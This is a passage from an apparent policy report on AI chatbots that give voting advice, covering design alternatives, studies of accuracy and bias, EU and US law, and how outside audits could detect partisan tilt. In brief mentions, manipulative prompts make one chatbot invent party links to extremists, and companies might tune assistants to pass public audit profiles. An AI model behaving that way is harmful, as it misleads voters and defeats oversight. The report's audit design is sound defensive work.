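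However, a rule that compares policy positions can't help the voter judge whether Bass or Raman was more likely to keep Pratt out. (Both advanced to the general election and Pratt did not.) The designer could show recent polls next to the ranking and leave the tactical decision to her.

### Sending the voter to a VAA

An assistant can refer voters to an established voting advice application (VAA) instead of recommending a party itself. Its own advice share is then zero, and voters can still get a recommendation. The influence passes to the VAA's maker, but outsiders can inspect the VAA's statements and the formula it uses to match voters with parties.

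The main drawback is that many people won't follow the link. Few participants in the BallotBot experiment by Ash and colleagues opened their link between surveys. Voters who ask for advice would probably click more often, but even if half of them clicked, the other half would get no recommendation.

Assistants are also inconsistent about referring people to other sources. For *AI and Elections*, the US pro-democracy organisation States United tested how often ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries mentioned a state's official election website. In early 2026 ChatGPT did so in 39% of its answers. The figure was 88% for questions about where to vote, which a chatbot can't answer without the voter's address, and 34% for everything else. Google's summaries mentioned an official site in 56% of cases until February, when Google began replacing them with lists of links. The lists had about ten links instead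 of four, but no guidance on which to open.

Some elections have no VAA. American voters can use VoteMate, a nonprofit's chatbot that answers questions about the user's own ballot, from the presidency to local judges. It draws on data from Ballotpedia, and other organisations will be able to embed it in their websites, according to GlobeNewswire's *Ballotpedia Names VoteMate Official AI Partner* (2026). According to Stanford Impact Labs, a research team plans to compare VoteMate's accuracy and neutrality with those of leading general models.

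### Answering only from checked documents

A source-grounded guide mainly reduces correlated errors. It relies less on what the model learned in training, and anyone can read the documents it uses. Ash and colleagues found that participants were 73% more likely to look up additional ballot proposals when they could use BallotBot, a chatbot that used only California's official voter guide, instead of the online version of the printed guide.

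The German tool wahl.chat had more trouble. Five students built it before the February 2025 federal election, using party programmes and OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to TUM's *Wahl.chat*. Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*, asked it where five parties stood on the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements, wording each question in two ways. Its answers differed from the parties' own in 25% of cases, and 21 of the 380 answers (5.5%) gave the opposite position. A similar tool, WAHLWEISE, differed from the parties in more than half of cases, and manipulative prompts made it invent links between parties and right-wing extremists.

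Some of these differences are not the chatbots' fault, because parties answer the Wahl-O-Mat directly and their manifestos don't always contain a position on the same question, as WAHLWEISE's maker told heise online's *Electorally*. But a chatbot should say when it can't find a position, and wahl.chat sometimes guessed instead. The liberal FDP had agreed that new heating systems should be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.chat inferred from the FDP's support for climate-friendly technology that the party might be opposed, and answered one version of the question with a plain "no". TU Dortmund reports that some answers also changed from one day to the next.

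An error rate of 5.5% means about two reversed positions per party. If those positions went into the Wahl-O-Mat's formula, they could change a party's match with a voter by about 5 percentage points, enough to reorder parties with similar scores. Models newer than GPT-4o probably make fewer mistakes, but no model can find a position in a manifesto that doesn't contain it. States United found factual errors in 7% to 8% of answers in autumn 2025 and none a few months later, although its questions were mostly about how to vote and who was running.

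Whoever selects the documents also keeps some influence. A guide that uses only manifestos leaves out what parties did in office, which may flatter a government with a poor record. Wahl.chat's developers added information on how parties had voted in parliament. According to heise online's *Bundestag election*, users could also ask the chatbot to assess whether a proposal was feasible. The feature is useful, but a party's manifesto is a poor source for such assessments, so they depend more on the model's judgment and on which other sources it finds.

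### Leaving the choice of party to a published rule

In this design, the chatbot passes the voter's answers to ordinary software, which calculates the ranking with a published formula and always gives the same result for the same answers. The chatbot only explains that result. The company can't change a party's advice share through the calculation without changing something that outsiders can check. If Gemini had only explained the results of the benchmark that Atkinson and Saproza used, its surplus of AfD recommendations would have disappeared.

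Three Dutch experiments come close to this design. Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout (2026), in *In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, added a chatbot to a copy of StemWijzer, which still calculated the match. Users could click buttons for the meaning of a term, the current situation, or the arguments for and against, or they could type their own questions. AI software interpreted typed questions, but the researchers had written all the answers in advance, with equal numbers of arguments on each side.

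| Study | Participants | Compared with | How often chatbot users asked for information | Typed questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (2023) | 93 students | VAA without explanations | 45% of statements | 48% |
| 2 (2023) | 144 people, approached in places such as hairdressers | VAA without explanations | 24% of statements | – |
| 3 (2024) | 159 people | VAA with clickable explanations | Less often than with clickable explanations | 28% |

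The 45% is an average across statements, not the share of students who used the chatbot. *Enhancing Voter Decision-Making*, a dataset record for the full version of the first study, describes a third group, whose chatbot waited for users to start the conversation. That chatbot worked about equally well.

In the first two studies, people with the chatbot found the VAA more useful and felt they knew more, but did no better on factual questions. This could be a problem if people who feel better informed follow advice more readily, which the studies didn't test.

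In the third study, the chatbot did no better than clickable text containing the same information, and people used it less. They opened the arguments for and against on roughly 18% to 22% of statements with the clickable text, compared with 6% to 12% with the chatbot. The samples are small, but the benefit seems to come mostly from having explanations available. A company could therefore use fixed, published explanations and lose little of that benefit.

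A chatbot that only explains the statements can still affect the match. Students in the first study skipped or gave a neutral answer to 13.6% of statements with the chatbot and 18.8% without it. Over 30 statements, that is about one and a half more "agree" or "disagree" answers per person. Explanations that favoured one side could tilt those answers and perhaps others, which would bias the match even if the formula worked correctly. The risk is greater when a model writes each explanation on the spot, because nobody can check the text beforehand.

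### Asking for the voter's views first

An assistant that asks for the voter's views and priorities before recommending anything has less need to rely on its own views. When Convovo's researchers told GPT and Grok nothing about the voter, the two models mostly picked opposite parties. In a separate test, Gemini had voters' views and mostly agreed with the German benchmark. The tests differed and were run in different countries, so the contrast is only weak evidence.

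This design requires patience from the voter. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, tested a GPT-4o chatbot on 331 people in Germany in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. Users could ask it anything, then choose the parties and topics to compare. The chatbot presented ten statements one at a time, explained how the user's answers fitted the chosen parties, and finished with a ranking. The median session lasted ten minutes. Although participants were paid, only 39% responded to all ten statements.

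Asking about fewer statements would help more people finish, but each statement, and the choice of which ones to include, would have more influence on the advice.

Most participants liked the chatbot. One of the ten people interviewed afterwards compared the Wahl-O-Mat's results to "a wall of text", and several valued being able to ask what something meant. The odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge were about twice as high for people without a degree as for people with a master's degree or higher. Semra Sevi and colleagues also found large effects on knowledge in three experiments in which nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation talked to a chatbot about their own policy priorities (described in Macdonald, 2026).

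However, the chatbot that Zhu and colleagues tested did the ranking itself, without a separate formula, so the model's defaults could still affect the result. Participants further to the right were more likely to think the chatbot was biased. All but one of the interviewees wanted to see its sources.

### Showing all the parties, with reasons

If an assistant lists every party with reasons for and against, voters can see when several fit them almost equally well. This should reduce the follow rate for whichever party comes first. The order still matters, so the assistant should sort the parties by a published match or, if it has none, shuffle them for each user so that every party comes first equally often.

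Assistants often leave candidates out. States United found that ChatGPT's list was incomplete in 89% of answers about races for governor, 36% for attorney general and 29% for secretary of state. Arizona, where at least nine people had declared for governor and more could still file, accounted for most of the gaps. An official candidate list would solve this, but a complete answer can be far too long to read in a chat window. In the Netherlands, for example, covering 15 parties on 30 statements would mean listing 450 positions.

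Ballot measures are simpler because there are only two sides. CivicChats, a research project at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University, lets users discuss a measure with a chatbot in three modes. In the first, the chatbot answers questions without favouring a side. In the second, it argues against the user's position, and in the third, it asks what values that position depends on and what would change the user's mind. According to *CivicChats*, the team's own account, the chatbot uses Ballotpedia's information on each measure but can also search the web, so its sources aren't fixed.

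The argumentative mode moves people in both directions, but not in equal numbers. Suppose 60% of users support a measure and 40% oppose it, and the chatbot changes the minds of 5% of each side. Then 3% of all users switch from yes to no and 2% switch from no to yes, so support falls to 59%. If many voters used such a mode, it would tend to shrink majorities on either side.

CivicChats' developers use another model to score conversations for qualities such as evenhandedness, but this doesn't measure the chatbot's effect on voters. They are also running a preregistered experiment that compares the three modes with non-chatbot sources. It tests how well people understand a ballot measure, how confident they are, how well they justify their position, and whether these results last a month. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes the experiment as under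 way, with no results yet.

### Letting the user choose among several advisers

When voters spread across several advisers, a bias in one reaches fewer people. For the March 2026 election in Rhineland-Palatinate, political scientists launched Party Check as an alternative to the Wahl-O-Mat. It places the parties using a survey of political scientists instead of the parties' own answers, according to Rhine-Main Universities' *RMU scientists develop Wahl-O-Mat alternative “Party-Check” for state elections in Rhineland-Palatinate*. An assistant could link to both, and a voter who got the same party from each would have some reassurance that the result didn't depend on who placed the parties.

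Using two advisers takes more time, and many people will probably use only the first one on the list, so whoever orders the list sets another default. Users might also pick an adviser because it shares their politics, which would make the advice less useful to them.

Chatbots with different brands aren't necessarily independent advisers, either. Wahl.chat, BallotBot and the chatbot that Zhu and colleagues tested all ran on versions of GPT-4o, so a bias in that model could have affected all three.

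### How VAA makers limit their own influence

Makers of voting advice applications (VAAs) limit their influence mostly by dividing decisions among different groups. With the Wahl-O-Mat, for example, one group drafts the statements and the parties answer them, so neither controls the whole ranking.

Parties that place themselves can still answer strategically. *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* (Stockinger, Maas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat, which runs a VAA with a political map, suspected at least one party of designing its answers to land in an empty corner of the map. Kieskompas's checks on parties' answers and Party Check's expert survey both guard against this.

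VAA researchers have also tried to agree on common standards. In 2013, about 30 political scientists met in Lausanne and produced the Lausanne Declaration, which covers questionnaires, matching rules, usability and the ethics of running a VAA. In *Quality Standards of Voting Advice Applications*, Marschall, Fivaz and colleagues call it the only attempt so far to set quality standards for VAAs, but consider it "largely outdated", partly because AI chatbots have arrived.

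VAAs don't fully meet such standards themselves. Stockinger and colleagues assessed several European VAAs against the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and gave them low scores on most requirements. The researchers wanted VAA makers to be more open about how subjective the recommendations are, involve a wider range of people in the design, and explain the formula in terms users can understand.

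Better procedures can't remove the influence of whoever chooses the statements in a voting advice application. Ladner points out in *Normative and Ethical Perspectives on Voting Advice Applications* that this choice determines which political issues count and forces small or single-issue parties to take positions on subjects that may not matter to them. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that AI developers can likewise only approximate neutrality.

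### What a general assistant could adopt

The company behind a general assistant could publish the documents, party positions and formula that the assistant uses to give advice on an election. It could keep them fixed during the campaign even if it updated the model, because the formula would run as separate software. It could also send each party its recorded positions and publish any objections.

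Setting up editorial boards would be much harder. StemWijzer needs a team of editors for a single national election, while ChatGPT's users vote in thousands of national, regional and local contests. Connecting the assistant to existing VAAs would be more practical, and would let voters answer the statements in the chat instead of following a link. ProDemos let Kamoen and colleagues use a copy of StemWijzer for research, but it might not let a commercial company do the same. Where there is no VAA, the assistant could use the official candidate list and the candidates' own statements, and tell the voter what information is missing.

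The company would still decide which questions trigger the matching tool. The assistant might use it when someone asks whom to vote for, but answer in its own words when someone asks which party would do most for farmers. If half of all requests for advice bypassed the tool and the assistant's own answers favoured a party by 10 points, that party's overall advice share would be 5 points too high. To prevent this, the company would have to use the tool whenever the assistant would otherwise recommend a party.

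## Outside audits, disclosure and election law

A company can promise to handle every request for voting advice with a published formula, but its users can't tell whether it does. As of December 2026, neither EU law nor US federal law requires AI companies to publish how often their assistants recommend each party. New EU duties will soon give regulators and researchers more access, but these duties may not cover ordinary chatbot conversations. Outsiders can run audits already, because detecting a tilt as large as the German one takes only about 300 voter profiles per test.

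### Whether the AI Act covers a chatbot

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, whose providers must assess risks, keep logs and documentation, and ensure accuracy. One high-risk category is AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote.

Whether a system counts as high-risk usually depends on the word "intended". According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system qualifies only if its provider intends it to influence voters, and no proof that it changed votes is needed. An unintended bias therefore doesn't make an assistant high-risk, however many votes it changes.

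The table applies the draft to the main kinds of tool.

| Tool | High-risk under the draft? |
| --- | --- |
| Questionnaire with a fixed scoring formula | No, because it isn't an AI system |
| AI tool that asks for a voter's views and presents the closest party | Yes |
| Chatbot that a party uses to win over voters | Yes |
| General chatbot that refuses to give voting advice, or gives only neutral facts | No |
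| General chatbot that recommends parties | Unclear |

*Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), reads the draft as treating general chatbots that lack safeguards the same way as dedicated voting advice tools. But the Commission states only that general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards" are not high-risk. A company could argue that it doesn't specifically intend its assistant to influence votes, and the Commission's definition would support that argument. EPD wants the Commission to state the rule explicitly and specify which safeguards are enough. The Commission's answer would affect chatbots like those in Brazil that declined to recommend a candidate but then ranked the candidates.

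The draft also gives companies a reason to refuse to give voting advice. An assistant that always refuses is not high-risk, but one that asks for a voter's views, passes them to a published formula and explains the result probably is, because it closely resembles the Commission's example of an AI voting advice application (VAA). The same formula on an ordinary website would not come under the Act. Companies can still offer high-risk assistants, but the extra work could discourage them from choosing a design that limits their influence.

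In October 2025, before the Commission published its draft, the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) released its audit and argued that AI systems that give voting advice should start to meet the high-risk requirements, for example on accuracy and consistency. It also called on providers to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. This second demand goes further than the Act, which allows high-risk systems to operate if they meet the requirements. The authority doesn't think StemWijzer and Kieskompas give voting advice, because they show where parties stand and which ones fit the user best. The Commission describes AI-based VAAs in almost the same way but calls their results personalised recommendations.

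None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The EU moved their starting date for this category from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament updates, lists only one standard, on quality management, as published by October 2026. The duties will come too late for France's presidential election in spring 2027. The Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026, but they won't bind the courts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

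### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first chatbot to receive this designation, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply (The Brussels Times, *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers*, 2026).

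The designation covers search more clearly than conversation. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reports that a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the question is still open because OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search service, which could include the chat function. Voters may not notice the boundary, because the same assistant can search the web for one answer and rely on its training for the next.

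The Commission could have designated ChatGPT a platform instead. But platform law protects companies from liability for material their users upload, so, as Stan points out, that designation would have implied that a model's output is someone else's material.

The DSA can also cover assistants inside services that the Commission has designated, such as the AI summaries in Google Search and Grok on X. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's data access rules to study whether Google's summaries draw readers away from news sites. From January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study risks to elections. They could ask how many people seek voting advice, a figure that is not publicly available.

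Designated companies must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. That is not often enough for elections, since an audit could take place ten months before the vote. The DSA doesn't specifically require auditors to count recommendations by party, either.

### Political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, requires labels that identify the sponsor and restricts the use of personal data to target ads. It mainly covers paid messages and messages that are part of a campaign, so it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot recommendation. It also covers in-house messages designed to influence a vote, so it might apply to a company that secretly steered its assistant towards a party. A regulator would still have to prove that the company designed the assistant's messages to influence the vote.

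Advertising inside chatbots will make this regulation more important. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that OpenAI has announced ads in ChatGPT across Europe and that the DSA will require it to publish a repository of those ads. Outsiders could then check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to accept no political ads.

### What the US can require

The First Amendment would make a ban like Brazil's hard to defend in the United States. Such a ban would single out speech about candidates, which American courts protect more strongly than almost any other kind. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. A law requiring chatbots to give every party equal space would face a similar objection.

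Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about which posts to show as protected expression, but it left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected too. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech.

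Disclosure rules have a better chance in court, since US courts often let governments require companies to publish plain facts about their services. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A law requiring weekly counts of election questions would probably be easier to defend than one requiring a company to explain what it considers neutral.

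State laws on AI and elections have mostly dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. More than half the states had such laws by the end of 2025, and some have failed in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive AI election content, one on free-speech grounds and the other because it conflicted with federal protection for online platforms. Neither law dealt with chatbot recommendations that are honest but favor one side.

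American auditors therefore rely mostly on what they can see from outside. States United collected 899 answers from ChatGPT and Google in two rounds without special access. Companies' terms of use often forbid automated collection, so larger audits would be safer if companies or legislators explicitly allowed it.

### How a German court halted the Wahl-O-Mat

A German court has already ruled against a default in a voting tool. Before the European Parliament election of May 2019, Wahl-O-Mat users could compare their answers with those of at most eight parties at a time, although about 40 were standing. Volt, a small new party, argued that this put lesser-known parties at a disadvantage. On May 20, six days before the vote, a court in Cologne ordered the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) to stop offering the tool in that form. The court found that the limit violated the parties' constitutional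 right to equal opportunities, according to DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019).

The tool used the same formula to match voters with every party, and users could run the comparison again with eight other parties. But most people will start with parties they have heard of, and many will stop there. A party that only 5% of users selected would appear in at most 5% of results, however well it matched other users.

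The bpb took the Wahl-O-Mat offline and appealed. Three days after the order, it settled with Volt before the higher administrative court in Münster. Volt accepted the existing version for the remaining days of the campaign, and the bpb agreed to let users compare all the parties in future, which they can now do.

The dispute shows that a legal remedy can work quickly when the fault is visible, but voters lost the tool for three days in the last week of the campaign. The bpb had little chance to settle earlier. In a reply that FragDenStaat published, it said Volt had written to it but had applied to the court before the agency could respond.

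A party bringing the same case against a chatbot company would face two obstacles. First, the right to equal opportunities binds the bpb because it is a state body, and it doesn't apply to a private company in the same way. Second, the party would need evidence. Volt could point to a limit that every user could see, but the Dutch Christian democrats would have needed an audit to learn that chatbots almost never recommended them.

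### A workable audit

Governments could require the following regime by law, and companies could also accept it voluntarily.

A group of universities or a nonprofit research institute should run the audit, with funding agreed before the campaign. An election authority can commission it but shouldn't choose the voter profiles or score the answers. The companies being audited shouldn't choose the auditor.

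Auditors should run the first round of tests about three months before the election and the second when the list of parties is final. They should then test weekly for the last six weeks. The Dutch authority published its results eight days before the election, which warned voters but left companies little time to correct anything and retest.

The auditor needs one fixed, public set of profiles so anyone can repeat the test and compare results over time. A company could adjust its assistant to do well on that set, so the auditor also needs secret profiles. These stop being secret once the auditor enters them into the company's product, so each round needs a new sample from a large survey. If a party's advice share is close to the benchmark in the public set but far above it in the secret one, the company may have tuned its assistant to the public test.

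The auditor should use the public app, with ordinary accounts in the country holding the election, and test the programming interface separately. Different test conditions must run at the same time. States United wanted to know whether Google would answer differently for an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing, but it used that account only after Google had begun replacing its summaries with lists of links. All 79 answers were lists, so the study can't show whether the browsing history made any difference.

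For each assistant, an audit report should give the share of advice favoring each party, the share of refusals and a range of benchmarks. It should also show the results for undecided voters, who are the most likely to follow the advice. Fixed publication dates would prevent the auditor from timing a report to help or hurt a party.

**Notice of changes.** During the campaign, companies should tell the auditor within a day about any change to the model, system prompt, refusal rules or search sources that could affect political answers. US federal contractors have seven days to report increased bias, which would be too long in the final week. Auditors still need this notice even if they can ask the assistant about changes, because its explanation may not be accurate. When States United asked Google's AI why its format had changed, the response cited accuracy and advertising revenue, but that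 isn't reliable evidence of Google's reasons.

**Usage counts.** Each week, companies should report how many accounts asked for voting advice and how many received a recommendation for each party. They can do this without handing over any conversations, and should leave out very small counts so that nobody can identify individuals. These counts would replace surveys as the best measure of reach and show what advice real voters received. Companies would have to classify the conversations themselves, so the auditor should test their classifiers on conversations that the auditor has written.

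### How many profiles are enough

The number of profiles depends on how small a tilt the audit has to detect. Suppose an auditor wants to tell an advice share of 29% from one of 19%, roughly the AfD's gap in the German audit, by giving one group of voter profiles to one assistant and a separate group to another. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

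n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.29 × 0.71 + 0.19 × 0.81) ÷ (0.29 − 0.19)² ≈ 282

A more cautious version of the formula gives about 305, so 300 profiles per group is a reasonable figure. The number rises quickly as the gap narrows:

| Advice shares to tell apart | Profiles per group |
| --- | --- |
| 29% and 19% | 282 |
| 24% and 19% | 1,055 |
| 21% and 19% | 6,268 |
| 5% and 2% | 585 |

The difference in the last row is roughly the size of the gap for Die Linke in the German audit. An audit built to detect a tilt towards a large party could therefore easily miss a tilt that halves a small party's share.

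An auditor needs fewer profiles to compare an assistant with a benchmark if both receive the same ones. If the assistant adds an AfD recommendation for 15% of profiles and removes one for 5%, the AfD's share rises by the same 10 points, but about 155 profiles are enough to detect the change.

The profiles must be independent. Asking 100 profiles three times each doesn't give 300 independent answers, because Gemini repeated its first recommendation 85% of the time. Putting several voters in one request can also reduce the information their answers provide. With 20 voters per table, as in the German audit, even a correlation of 0.05 between answers in the same table would multiply the required number of answers by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, from about 300 to 585.

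The audit takes 19,200 conversations, with 300 public and 300 secret profiles, four assistants and eight rounds. This is feasible because it is close to the 18,360 answers in the large Brazilian study.

But an audit this large will also produce false alarms. Checking seven parties on four assistants in eight rounds means 224 tests, and about 11 would appear significant by chance even if no assistant favoured any party. The auditor should report a tilt only after a new sample has confirmed it. Requiring a second significant result in the same direction would cut the expected number of false alarms to about 0.3, but it would also delay the report by up to a week and make a real tilt more likely to go unreported.

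The right sample size also depends on how many people use chatbots for voting advice. In the modest-use case, a two-point tilt moves only 1,000 votes and may not justify 6,000 profiles per group. In the heavy-use case, the same tilt moves 20,000 votes, which would justify the larger audit.

### What audits miss

Audits run from new accounts miss advice that depends on a user's earlier conversations. Auditors can build accounts with invented histories, but they have to guess which details matter. Volunteers could share their real conversations, though people who agree to this probably differ from other users.

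Audits can also miss changes made between tests. If a company alters its assistant for two days, a weekly test on a random day has a two-in-seven chance of falling during the change. If a test on one of those days has an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point tilt, the overall chance of detection is about 23%. Such changes can be irregular. States United found that Google's written summaries returned on some days in February and then disappeared again. Notice from the company helps auditors catch such changes, but only if the company is honest and knows that a change matters.

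An audit also can't show how many votes the advice changes. Usage counts would show how many people the advice reaches, but experiments would have to measure what share of them follow it.

### When the auditor becomes influential

A government auditor could gain some of the influence it is supposed to check. If companies face fines or bad publicity for departing from the auditor's benchmark, they will adjust their assistants to match it. The auditor would then set the defaults for all of these assistants at once.

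Suppose four equally popular assistants each lean by 10 points, independently of one another, so their typical net tilt is 5 points. If all four switch to an official benchmark that favours the governing party by 6 points, each assistant becomes less biased, but the net tilt rises to 6 points. An audit against the same benchmark would not detect this tilt.

Even an honestly chosen benchmark could have this effect. Straight-line distance, for example, tends to favour moderate parties, and a government of moderate parties might sincerely think it the most sensible rule. An auditor can reduce this risk by publishing several benchmarks and setting no pass mark, so that companies have no single target to copy. Opposition parties should be able to challenge the method in court before the election and inspect the profiles afterwards.

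The auditor's announcements can also affect a campaign. The Dutch authority's warning was accurate and useful, but supporters of the two parties it named might have taken it as criticism. A second auditor with separate funding, perhaps a university abroad, could repeat the test and give voters who distrust the government a reason to trust the result.
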